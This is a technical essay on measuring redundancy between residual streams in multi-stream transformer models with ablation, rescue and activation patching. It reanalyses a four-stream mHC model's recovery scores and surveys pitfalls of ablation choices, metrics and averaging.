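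If the two effects are equally large (a = b) and point in the same direction, c is 4a and each stream recovers 75%. If they are equally large but at right angles, c is 2a and each stream recovers 50%. Two streams can therefore score 75% each even though neither compensates for the loss of the other.

Opposing effects can make a score negative. If a and b are equal and ρ is below −½, the shifts from removing the two streams partly cancel, so removing both does less damage than removing one. Restoring one stream then makes the output worse. Yu and colleagues report negative scores for one stream at several middle layers of a two-stream mHC model. Opposing effects are one possible explanation.

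For unequal effects in the same direction, the formula becomes sqrt(c) = sqrt(a) + sqrt(b). Dividing by sqrt(c) gives a condition on the recovery scores alone:

sqrt(1 − R_i) + sqrt(1 − R_j) = 1

We'll call the left-hand side the root sum. If ρ is less than 1, the joint damage is smaller and the root sum is larger than 1. Under the two assumptions, additive effects cannot give a root sum below 1, whatever their sizes and directions, so a value below 1 suggests real redundancy.

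Averaging the damage over tokens doesn't change this limit, because the variances and the correlation can be averaged in the same way. When recovery scores are averaged over layers, the root sum of the averaged scores is never smaller than the average of the layers' root sums. If it is below 1, at least one layer's root sum must also be below 1, though there could still be redundancy at particular layers when it is above 1.

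### The benchmark applied to small networks

Damage in the three small networks is measured by the mean squared error, which is exactly quadratic, so the benchmark holds without approximation. The table adds two more networks. Network D reads stream 1 and, if stream 1 is missing, outputs half of stream 2. Network E outputs x if both streams hold it and zero otherwise.

| Network | Recovery from restoring stream 1 | Recovery from restoring stream 2 | Difference | Root sum |
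|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads stream 1 only | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 1 |
| B: averages both streams | 75% | 75% | 0 | 1 |
| C: full-strength spare | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| D: half-strength spare | 100% | 75% | 25 points | 0.5 |
| E: needs both streams | 0% | 0% | 0 | 2 |

The plain sum of the scores is 150%, which would wrongly class network B as redundant. The root sum puts it exactly on the additive limit. Network D is both redundant and asymmetric, like the genes ANT and AIL6.

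A network can also combine its streams unequally without any backup. If it takes 80% of its output from stream 1 and 20% from stream 2, the errors are 0.64 without stream 1 and 0.04 without stream 2. The recovery scores are then 96% and 36%, and the root sum is 1. The scores differ by 60 percentage points, and so do the weights. These differences match for any additive pair whose effects point in the same direction, so the difference in scores shows how unequally such a network relies on its two streams.

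A root sum above 1 is harder to interpret. Network E gets 2 because its streams are complementary, but two additive effects of equal size with ρ = −½ give the same scores. Partial redundancy can also go unnoticed when the effects point in different directions, because the extra joint damage may not bring the root sum below 1.

The joint ablation is essential for these comparisons. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) divides the connections in a network into AND, OR and ADDER gates. In its terms, network C is an OR gate, E is an AND gate and B is an ADDER. It proves that removing parts of an intact network cannot recover a complete OR gate, and that restoring parts of a disrupted network cannot recover a complete AND gate. For two streams, removal measures the importance of stream i as a, the damage from removing it while j is present. Restoration measures it as c −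 b, the damage undone by restoring it while j is absent. These values are 0 and 1 in network C, and 1 and 0 in network E. Measuring a, b and c gives both values.

### When the effects are large

Removing a whole stream may shift the logits too much for the quadratic formula. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that the formula predicted poorly at the largest disturbances tested, and the paper's results depart from the small-shift pattern above a divergence of about 0.25. Peng and colleagues plot the damage from ablating streams on scales that run to about 3.

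The benchmark can be far off. Suppose a model choosing between two tokens gives one a probability of 0.99, and removing either stream lowers that token's logit by 3, while removing both lowers it by 6. The effects on the logit are additive, so neither stream backs up the other. But the single damages are 0.145 each and the joint damage is 1.554, so each stream recovers 91% and the root sum is 0.61. A researcher would wrongly conclude from these values that the streams are redundant.

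The error can also go the other way. If the intact model gives both tokens a probability of 0.5 and each removal shifts the logit by 4, the single damages are 1.325 and the joint damage is 3.307. Restoring either stream then recovers only 60% of the joint damage, and the root sum is 1.27. An uncertain prediction changes at the first removal, whereas a confident one can stay nearly the same until the second. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found a similar effect in a real model. KL divergence rose almost like a step even when the disturbance grew steadily at the last layer, where only the conversion to probabilities remained.

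We can avoid the quadratic approximation by computing the additive prediction directly. For each possible next token, we multiply its probability without stream i by its probability without stream j and divide by its intact probability. We then rescale the results to sum to 1. These are the probabilities the model would have if the two logit shifts added. Their divergence from the intact probabilities is the expected joint damage, and computing it requires no further runs of the model. In both examples it equals the measured joint damage exactly, so the comparison no longer falsely suggests redundancy.

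The remaining assumption, that the logit shifts add, can fail even if no stream takes over another's work. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) disturbed the residual stream at an early layer and measured the response near the end of the network. Small disturbances to ordinary activations had little effect there, a pattern called activation plateaus. Suppose the later layers of network B could correct any error of up to x/2. Removing one stream would then do no damage and removing both would do full damage, so B would score 100% in both directions, like C. B would count as functionally redundant because either stream is enough, but the remaining stream would contribute no more than before. *AINTEGUMENTA-LIKE genes have partly overlapping functions with AINTEGUMENTA* interprets its flower genes in much the same way, with the trait depending on the sum of the genes'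 activities.

One precaution is to run the same test on components that should be unrelated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this for attention heads in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. Three of the heads normally supply the name, and eight others back them up. Ablating all eleven together lowered the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, while the drops from ablating each head alone added up to 0.67. For eleven random heads, the joint effect was close to the sum, so the excess doesn't come merely from removing eleven heads at once.

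When redundancy is strong, the choice of benchmark matters less. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studied six feed-forward neurons that together support the use of "an" before a vowel. It ablated every feed-forward neuron in the same layers except these six and a set of always-active ones. The divergence from the intact model was 0.06 with all six present and 4.56 with none. Removing any one of the six left it at 0.06 to 0.07.

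One neuron was much more effective than this suggests, since keeping only that neuron gave a divergence of 0.68. If we treat it as one pathway and the other five as another, a is at most 0.07, b is 0.68 and c is 4.56. Restoring the single neuron recovers 85% of the joint damage, and restoring the other five recovers at least 98%. The root sum is about 0.5. If the effects were additive, the quadratic formula would limit the joint damage to at most about 1.2, roughly a quarter of the measured value. That formula is unreliable at a divergence of 4.56, so the exact additive prediction would be a better check. By contrast, in a group of neurons for copying text from the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the others could not replace it.

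## What did ablation and rescue find in a four-stream language model?

Peng and colleagues tested ablation and rescue on a four-stream mHC model that they trained and released. They also compared the streams by CKA and by activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one recorded on a different input. CKA and patching appear to sort the streams, numbered 0 to 3, into the same two groups. The rescue scores don't follow this grouping, and they are weaker evidence of redundancy than their size suggests.

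### A lightly trained model

The model has the same shape as GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, 20 attention heads per layer and 781 million parameters. Each stream has 1,280 features. Peng and colleagues trained it on Dolma, a public text dataset.

The model was trained on few tokens for its size. The paper's table of settings gives a total of about 3.18 billion, but it also lists at least 10,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, which would make at least 5 billion. By comparison, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model in mdouglas's *llm.c checkpoint* was trained on 150 billion tokens, roughly 30 to 47 times as many.

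Because its training was short, the model passed the check of factual knowledge on only 0.3% of the prompts. The experiments therefore can't show much about how the streams carry facts.

### Two groups of streams

Peng and colleagues used CKA to compare the streams with one another within each layer, on a sample of 10,000 texts from the Pile dataset called Pile-10k. In the middle layers, the streams split into two groups, with high CKA inside each group and lower CKA between them. The groups appear to be streams 0 and 2, and streams 1 and 3.

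The CKA scores may be high because all the streams combine the same layer outputs, though in different proportions. The streams could form two groups if most layers write to streams 0 and 2 in similar proportions, and to streams 1 and 3 in proportions that are similar to each other but different from the first pair's. CKA's small-sample bias is unlikely to explain the high scores. With 1,280 features and one activation vector from each of 10,000 texts, independent noise would score about 0.11, and more vectors would lower that further.

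For activation patching, Peng and colleagues ran the model on the original prompt and on a version with replaced tokens. They then moved one stream's activations from one run into the other to measure how strongly the output responds to that stream's information about the replaced tokens. The output was more sensitive to streams 0 and 2 than to streams 1 and 3.

Up to this point, similarity looks like a good guide to use. The streams that resemble each other also respond alike to patching.

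### Reading the rescue scores

The rescue experiment covers all six pairs of streams, and the scores below are averages over layers. Peng and colleagues contrast two pairs, which appear to be the two high-CKA pairs:

| Pair | Recovery from restoring the first stream | Recovery from restoring the second stream | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streams 0 and 2 | 80.61% | 74.78% | 5.83 points | 155.39% |
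| Streams 1 and 3 | 66.56% | 82.42% | 15.86 points | 148.98% |

Each score reflects the damage from the stream that stays missing. Restoring stream 3 while stream 1 stays at zero undoes 82.42% of the joint damage, so losing stream 1 alone does 17.58% as much damage as losing both. Losing stream 3 alone does 33.44% as much, nearly twice the damage of losing stream 1. The same subtraction gives 25.22% for losing stream 0 and 19.39% for losing stream 2.

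Peng and colleagues also plot the difference between the two scores layer by layer. The difference stays near zero for streams 0 and 2, which they take as a sign that these streams are interchangeable. It consistently favours stream 3 over stream 1. They conclude that two streams can be highly similar without being interchangeable.

The consistent sign matters because the averages cover all layers, while the two CKA groups appear in the middle layers. If the difference between streams 1 and 3 had come only from the first or last layers, it would have been weak evidence about streams with high CKA.

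The difference is larger for two of the remaining four pairs, at 25.71 points for streams 0 and 1 and 22.63 points for streams 1 and 2. It is smallest for streams 2 and 3, at 1.29 points.

These figures suggest that the model depends clearly less on stream 1 than on any other stream, about equally on streams 2 and 3, and slightly more on stream 0 than on stream 2. The clear differences between stream 1 and each of the other streams aren't three separate findings, because they all depend on the damage from removing only stream 1.

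CKA doesn't predict how evenly the model uses the two streams in a pair. The model uses streams 2 and 3 most evenly, even though they appear to belong to different groups. It uses the other two pairs that appear to cross groups, streams 0 and 1 and streams 1 and 2, less evenly than either pair within a group.

Ablation and patching also give different results for stream 3. Under patching, it is one of the less sensitive streams, along with stream 1, but zeroing it does about as much damage as zeroing stream 2. This may be because the two interventions change different things. Suppose a stream has a part m that is the same for every input and a part d that depends on the replaced tokens. Patching changes only d, while zeroing removes both. If stream 3 has a small d and a large m that later layers rely on, zeroing it would change the output a lot and patching it would change the output little.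 We could test this by replacing each stream with its average activation, which removes d but keeps m.

### Is any pair redundant?

The scores in the two directions for streams 0 and 2 average 77.7%, only slightly more than the 75% that two equal effects can give by adding. Peng and colleagues' standard would count these streams as redundant because both scores are high.

Two streams can also be evenly used without being interchangeable. Streams 2 and 3 are more evenly used than streams 0 and 2, and the network that averages two streams uses them equally even though neither backs up the other. To look for redundancy, we need to compare the damage from ablating both streams together with the sum of the damage from ablating each alone.

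The root sum makes this comparison. For streams 1 and 3 it is

sqrt(1 − 0.8242) + sqrt(1 − 0.6656) = 0.419 + 0.578 ≈ 1.00

and for streams 0 and 2 it is

sqrt(1 − 0.8061) + sqrt(1 − 0.7478) = 0.440 + 0.502 ≈ 0.94

Additive effects can't give a value below 1 if the shifts to the logits are small. The value for streams 1 and 3 together is almost exactly 1, and streams 0 and 2 are the only pair clearly below 1.

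The two terms for streams 1 and 3 also show how unequally the model uses them. A network that takes 42% of its output from stream 1 and 58% from stream 3, with neither replacing the other, would give almost the same recovery scores. The asymmetry that Peng and colleagues stress could therefore reflect a fairly modest imbalance. Unlike network A, which ignores its second stream, the model uses stream 1.

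If we treat the averages for streams 0 and 2 as if they came from a single layer, their root sum of 0.94 implies that the joint damage is about 1/0.94², or 1.13, times the largest amount that additive effects allow. By comparison, the joint damage for the six neurons that support the word "an" was about four times that limit. Any redundancy between streams 0 and 2 therefore looks weak, at least on average.

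The two pairs with the highest sums are streams 0 and 2, and streams 1 and 3. This may be because the streams in each pair are similar, even if they aren't redundant. Removing either of two similar streams is likely to push the predictions in a similar direction, and effects in the same direction produce more joint damage than effects at right angles. CKA may therefore have predicted how well the effects of two removals align, which doesn't tell us whether either stream can take over the other's work.

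The broader conclusion that similar streams need not be equally important still holds under this rereading, because it requires only one pair with high CKA and unequal scores. Later papers cite the work mainly for that result. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues, 2026) lists it among reports of "asymmetric stream reliance". *cmHC* (2026), which proposes a different way of mixing streams, cites it as evidence that similar streams need not be interchangeable. The stronger claim, that streams 0 and 2 are interchangeable, depends on the small margin below 1.

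### How reliable is the small margin?

The margin would disappear if both scores for streams 0 and 2 were 2.8 percentage points lower. Peng and colleagues give no error bars, so we can't tell whether a different sample of text would change the scores by that much, or whether the 1.29-point difference between streams 2 and 3 is distinguishable from zero. We can't use the variation between layers to answer either question, because the layers belong to one network and aren't independent samples.

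Averaging the damage over layers probably hides some redundancy, because it can raise the root sum but never lower it. For example, suppose restoring a stream leaves 4% of the joint damage at one layer and 36% at another. The average is 20%, which has a square root of 0.447, but the two layers' square roots are 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. If the root sum for streams 0 and 2 is computed separately at each layer, the results therefore average at most 0.94.

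The same applies to streams 1 and 3. Their root sum before rounding is 0.998, so at least one layer must fall below 1, and the average over layers could be noticeably lower.

More seriously, the damage can be so large that we can't expect the small-shift formula behind the limit of 1 to be exact. At a divergence of 3, near the top of the plotted scales, the tokens the intact model would choose become about 20 times less likely on geometric average.

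Even a much smaller divergence can produce a false sign of redundancy. Suppose the intact model gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.9, removing either stream lowers that token's logit by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2. Removing one stream then causes damage of 0.059, and removing both causes damage of 0.294. The root sum is 0.89, which is further below the limit than the value for streams 0 and 2, even though neither stream is a backup for the other.

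If the intact prediction is uncertain, the error can go the other way and hide redundancy. A language model makes both confident and uncertain predictions in any long text, so we can't tell from the averages alone which error is larger. The root sums of 0.94 and 1.00 are too close together, and too close to the limit, to show that one pair is redundant and the other isn't.

Comparing the measured joint damage with the exact additive prediction would avoid this problem and show which layers and tokens have excess damage. Since the model is public, others could repeat the runs and make the comparison.

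### How far the results reach

All the results come from one trained model. Training again from a different random start might produce different groups or change which stream the model can most easily do without. The model was also trained only briefly, so if its streams began as copies, as they do in the original hyper-connections, they may have had little time to develop separate roles. The larger models that Zhao and colleagues examined need to be tested separately.

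Zeroing a stream removes its constant part along with its information about the input, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers activations unlike those they saw in training. The experiment also freezes the mixing weights, so the lack of clear redundancy in the scores applies only to a network that can't reroute around a missing stream.

Realmbird's *mhc-781m-mhc*, a separate model of the same shape, offers a limited comparison. Realmbird followed the training recipe of Peng and colleagues but used about 655 million tokens and only one of their two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the weights. Realmbird also trained a version with mHC-lite, which builds its residual mixer as an exact weighted average of permutations instead of by repeated rescaling.

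An informal post, *mhc interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks*, examined the mHC and mHC-lite models with a logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation to see which token it favours. In the example shown, most of the mHC model's streams favoured the same word, "floor", at the last layer, while the mHC-lite streams favoured different words, including "sofa" and "end". The relationships between streams may depend on how the model computes its mixer, even with the same shape and training settings. The post's ablations removed attention heads, not streams, so they don't test the rescue results.

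## When does an intervention give the wrong answer?

The recovery scores for the four-stream model all came from setting streams to zero. Replacing the streams with other values can change the size of the damage and even what we conclude about a pathway. The choice of metric, the treatment of the mixing weights and the way we average the results can also mislead us.

### What to put in place of an activation

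Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared the common replacements and proposed a new one, optimal ablation.

| Ablation | What replaces the activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | The loss of everything in the pathway, including any part that is the same for every input |
| Mean | The average activation over many inputs | The loss of whatever varies with the input |
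| Resample | The activation from another input, picked at random | The effect of information about the wrong input |
| Counterfactual | The activation from a matched input that differs in the detail the task depends on | The effect of changing that detail |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well the model could do without information from the pathway |

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

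One example is a classifier that must tell two inputs apart and depends entirely on one component. If the component carried no information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from its original output, which gave the correct label a probability of 1, would be log 2, or about 0.69. If we instead insert the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite.

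A constant part can have a similar effect. Suppose a stream holds 5 + d, where d has mean 0 and variance 1, and the next layer subtracts 5 and outputs d. Mean ablation makes the layer output 0, for a mean squared error of 1. Zero ablation makes it output −5, for an error of 26, of which 25 comes from removing the constant 5, which carries no information about the input. Resampling gives an error of 2, because it replaces d with an independent value whose variance adds to that of d.

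The mean is the best constant here because the later computation is linear and the error is squared, but it can be a poor choice in a nonlinear network. Suppose a stream holds +1 or −1 equally often, and the network multiplies x by the square of that value. The product is x for either sign. Replacing the value with its mean, 0, which the stream never takes, makes the product 0. Resampling the value or setting it to 1 leaves the product unchanged.

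Optimal ablation never does more damage than any other replacement chosen independently of the input. A random replacement does the average damage of many constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

### How much the choice matters

Li and Janson ablated the 156 attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. They measured the damage as the KL divergence from the intact model.

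| Ablation | Mean damage | Optimal damage as a share of this damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, using a better constant instead of zero would avoid about 89% of the damage from zeroing, even though neither constant carries information about the input. Zeroing also ranked the components differently from counterfactual ablation. But the counterfactual ranking isn't ground truth, because its replacements keep some information about the original input and can still cause errors in later layers.

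The choice of ablation method also changed how circuits compared. A circuit is a small set of connections that is supposed to reproduce a behaviour by itself. Researchers had worked out one by hand for the name task, and Li and Janson compared it with automatically found circuits by ablating everything outside each one. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, the damage was 84–85% lower for automatically found circuits with fewer connections than it was for the handmade circuit. With optimal ablation, it was only 29% lower for the best circuit of the same size.

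Later comparisons agree more on which component matters most than on how much it matters. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested factual recall in GPT-2 small and found that swapping, zeroing and averaging all ranked the first feed-forward layer highest, but the sizes of the effects depended on the method. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that averaging often separated groups of attention heads only weakly. It treats a large effect from zeroing as evidence only that the model needs those heads not to be removed completely. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods for finding important components performed much worse under zeroing than under swapping.

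Zero and mean ablation can give different estimates of an activation's effect. For a small activation h, zeroing changes the output by about −gh, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to h. The average of gh is the product of the two means plus the covariance of g and h. Mean ablation removes the product of the means and leaves only the covariance. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) estimated a mean-activation term and a covariance term for features of four language models and found them similar in size. The covariance term was larger in 52% of the estimates for GPT-2 but in only 17% of those for Llama-3.1-8B, so no fixed rule converts the effect of one ablation into the effect of the other.

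In a multi-stream model, two interventions on the same component can support very different conclusions about whether it matters. Zhao and colleagues replaced the residual mixers in the first 22 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, with the identity, which stops all mixing. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 41%. When they instead fixed each mixer at its average, perplexity rose by only 0.2%. The model depends on the mixing in those layers, but the mixing hardly has to change from token to token.

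The recovery scores of Peng and colleagues could therefore change considerably under mean or optimal ablation, even if the order of the streams stayed the same.

### Is "off-distribution" the problem?

Researchers often explain excess damage by saying that the ablation took the model "off-distribution", into a state that never occurred in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the related point that zero is an arbitrary value rather than a neutral one, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation.

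Li and Janson consider the usual explanation too imprecise for internal activations. We can usually predict a neuron's value almost exactly from the others in its layer, so replacing it with nearly any other value produces a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. This is harmless if later layers treat the new value like the old one. A natural activation can also mislead, as in the classifier with two inputs.

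One remedy is to train the network with dropout, which zeroes random components during training so that later layers learn to treat a zero as a missing component. But dropout also encourages the network to spread the same work over many components, so it would change the redundancy that an experimenter studying an existing network wanted to measure.

### A missing signal and a wrong signal

Trying both zeroing and resampling is often useful for parallel pathways. The table repeats the earlier mean squared errors for the three small networks with identical streams and adds the errors under resampling, which gives the affected stream an independent value x′, also with mean 0 and variance 1.

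| Network | Stream 1 zeroed | Stream 2 zeroed | Stream 1 resampled | Stream 2 resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads stream 1 only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B: averages both streams | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: reads stream 1, falls back on stream 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Resampling stream 1 leaves a plausible value there, so C doesn't switch to its spare. Resampling therefore reveals that C normally takes its output from stream 1, which zeroing one stream at a time did not. Replacing stream 1 with its mean would act like zeroing if it triggered the switch, but not otherwise.

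### When normalisation removes the evidence

A transformer layer usually starts by rescaling its input to a standard size. In the simplified form that Li and Janson use, it divides the input vector by its length.

Suppose two streams both hold the vector v, and a layer normalises their sum, 2v, to get v/||v||. If we delete either stream, the sum becomes v, which normalises to the same vector, so the layer's output doesn't change. Each stream therefore looks dispensable at this layer, although the layer reads both with equal weight.

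Deleting both streams leaves nothing to normalise and destroys the input, so the recovery scores, judged by this layer's output, are 100% in both directions, as in network C. The streams are functionally redundant here because either one is enough, but resampling shows that neither is an unused backup. If we replace v in either stream with a v′ of the same length at right angles to it, the sum v + v′ points 45 degrees away from v. In network C, only a change to stream 1 has an effect.

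Trained models meet the conditions for this example. The four streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash are still identical at the first attention layer. If the layer normalises its input and we freeze the read weights, zeroing one stream changes only the length of the vector the layer reads, as long as another stream has a positive read weight.

The missing length can still affect later layers, because the skip path isn't normalised. Let v be (1, 0), and suppose the layer adds its output, (0, 1), to both streams without mixing them. In the intact network, each stream becomes (1, 1), and the next layer reads their sum, (2, 2). If stream 1 is deleted first, the streams become (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the next layer reads (1, 2), which points about 18 degrees away from the original. So a deletion that doesn't change one layer's output can still change the next layer's input, and part of the damage at the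 network's output may come from this change in the proportions of v and the layer's output.

### What frozen mixing weights conceal

Freezing the mixing weights, as Peng and colleagues did, prevents rerouting around a missing stream, but it also removes any effect that the stream normally has on the routing.

Suppose stream 1 holds x, stream 3 holds an unrelated variable y, and stream 2 holds a switch. The layer uses the switch to set its read weights so that it reads either x or y, but it never reads stream 2 as content. If the weights are frozen, zeroing stream 2 does no damage because they already reflect the switch. If the weights are live, meaning they are recomputed after zeroing, and the layer falls back on averaging x and y, its mean squared error would be 0.5. Stream 2 would then look unused with frozen weights but important with live ones.

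With live weights, the measured effect combines the loss of content with any change in routing, so they aren't simply a better choice than frozen weights. Zhao and colleagues' result with averaged mixers suggests that freezing the early mixers hides little of their normal token-by-token behaviour in that model. But that result doesn't cover the read and write maps, and removing a stream could push the mixers well outside their normal range.

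### Activation patching

Activation patching avoids some of these problems because it takes the replacement from a real run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it in three steps:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
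3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one.

If the patched run gives "Paris" and the corrupted run doesn't, the component matters for the answer. We can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one.

The result depends on how we corrupt the prompt. One method adds strong random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, while another swaps these tokens for similar ones. In GPT-2 XL, adding noise gave a clear peak in the importance of feed-forward layers for factual recall, around layer 16. With swapped tokens, the peak was two to five times lower and no longer stood out.

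Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. On clean prompts of the name task, the three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output gave that name 58% of their attention. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the names' roles reversed, but noise left the attention split between the two names, at 26% and 21%. When Zhang and Nanda restored four earlier heads that steer the copying heads, they recovered the full preference for the right name after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

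### How the metric changes the result

Zhang and Nanda compared three metrics for measuring patching effects: the probability of the right answer, the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and KL divergence. In GPT-2 XL, they added up the effects at the last token of the subject and compared the total with that for the subject's middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping tokens, the last-token total was 4.33 times the middle-token total by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

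Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads on the name task. After the swap, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The threshold for detecting a head was a drop of about 0.027, so one of the two heads, with a drop of 0.022, was missed. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and probability missed both heads, but the logit difference still detected them.

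The logit difference is the recommended metric for most purposes. It ignores a head that raises every name's logit equally, since such a head doesn't help choose between names. KL divergence covers the whole output distribution but measures only the size of a change, not its direction. The patching results for the four-stream model used KL divergence, so they don't show whether patching streams 0 and 2 moved the output towards the other prompt's answer.

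Patching several layers together, like ablating two streams together, can have an effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. Zhang and Nanda corrupted inputs with noise, used probability as the metric, and found that patching 3, 5 or 10 adjacent layers at once gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as that sum. The layers may jointly compute something that none can compute alone, or patching them all may keep corrupted information from entering between them. Probability is also a nonlinear function of the logits, so some of the excess could arise even if the layers' effects on the logits were additive.

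### Waking a dormant path

Researchers often patch only one direction within an activation, hoping to isolate a single variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed by activating a path that the network doesn't normally use.

Their smallest example has three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3. For an input x, the units have values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h2 + h3, which equals x. Unit h1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit h2 is connected to the output but dormant, since it is always 0. Only h3 carries the input to the output.

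To patch along a direction, we measure how far two runs differ along a vector of length 1 and move the activation along that vector by the same amount. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and the dormant unit. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 produces. The patch does this without changing h3, because it uses the difference in h1 to activate h2.

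Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the name task. They trained a single direction in a feed-forward layer to carry the positions of the names and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
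| The part of that direction that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part that can't affect the layer's output | 0% | 0.0% |
| A direction trained on the residual stream instead | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within the layer removed almost half of that preference. Directions that combine a disconnected part with a dormant path are easy to find because the layer's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the disconnected part of a direction and patching again. If the effect largely disappears, the original patch probably activated a dormant path.

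In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations also vary in disconnected directions, and that a patch that uses this variation reveals a fact about the network's geometry. They also argue that a search has failed if the direction it finds flips only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% shift substantial because circuits often spread a signal over several components, and three such components together would change the answer.

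Wu and colleagues also argue that the recommended test rejects good explanations. They apply it to h3, the unit that actually carries the signal, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation uses a vector shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the definition of patching requires, the output is 5 and h3 passes. But the misleading direction also passes, because the network has only one output and both directions reduce to the same connected direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5. So we can't use the three-unit network to tell whether the test works. The GPT-2 results are better evidence, especially the failure of the whole-layer patch.

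When a network has parallel pathways, a successful patch along one direction shows that an experimenter can control the output through a pathway. To show that the network normally uses that pathway, we also need to find that the output changes when we replace the pathway's whole activation with one that occurs naturally.

### Averages and small denominators

Averaging can make opposite dependencies look like balanced use. Suppose a network relies only on stream 1 for half of its tokens and only on stream 2 for the other half. Removing the stream a token relies on always causes 1 unit of damage. Averaged over all tokens, removing either stream causes 0.5 units of damage and removing both causes 1. Each recovery score is 50% and the difference between them is zero, even though each token relies on only one stream. Two equal effects at right angles would give the same scores.

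The same can happen across layers if a model depends on one stream early and another late. With a signed metric, opposite effects can also cancel across prompts. A pathway that raises the right answer's logit by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average effect of zero. KL divergence avoids this problem, but the difference between two recovery scores does not.

Patching metrics that are ratios, such as recovery scores, become unreliable when the denominator is small. Wu and colleagues describe a model that assigns the right name a probability of 0.505. A patch that lowers this to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference, but the model's behaviour hardly changes.

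A recovery score can be very imprecise when the joint damage is small. If the joint damage is 2, an error of 0.005 in the damage from a single ablation moves the score by 0.25 percentage points. If the joint damage is 0.01, the same error moves it by 50 points. Averaging the scores over layers gives unreliable scores as much weight as reliable ones. Suppose one layer has a joint damage of 2 and a remaining damage of 0.4 after the rescue, for a score of 80%, while another has a joint damage of 0.01 and a remaining damage of 0.02, for a score of −100%. The average score is −10%, but adding up the damages across layers before dividing gives 79%.

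### Checks that make a verdict sturdier

- **Vary the replacement.** Repeat the single and joint ablations with zero, mean and resampled activations. With optimal ablation, the best constant for one stream can depend on whether the other is missing, so a rescue run that keeps the constant fitted for the pair is no longer the same as the best single ablation. Report which version the scores use.
- **Control for size.** After deleting a stream, rescale the others so that the layer's input keeps its original length, as some routing tests do by preserving the total weight. Damage that disappears after rescaling came from a change in proportions.
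- **Run with frozen and live mixing weights.** A large gap means that the stream affects the routing or that the model reroutes when the stream is missing.
- **Use a second metric.** Where the task has a clear right and wrong answer, the logit difference adds the direction of the change to its overall size in KL.
- **Patch the whole pathway as well as a direction within it.** For a trained direction, use separate examples for training and testing. Wu and colleagues criticise an experiment on factual recall that fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, since such a direction may work for no other fact.
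- **Report the three damages behind each pair of scores.** Resampling the texts many times and recomputing the scores gives error bars. Breaking the damages down by layer and by kind of token can expose opposite dependencies, and it shows where the joint damage is too small for a ratio to mean much.

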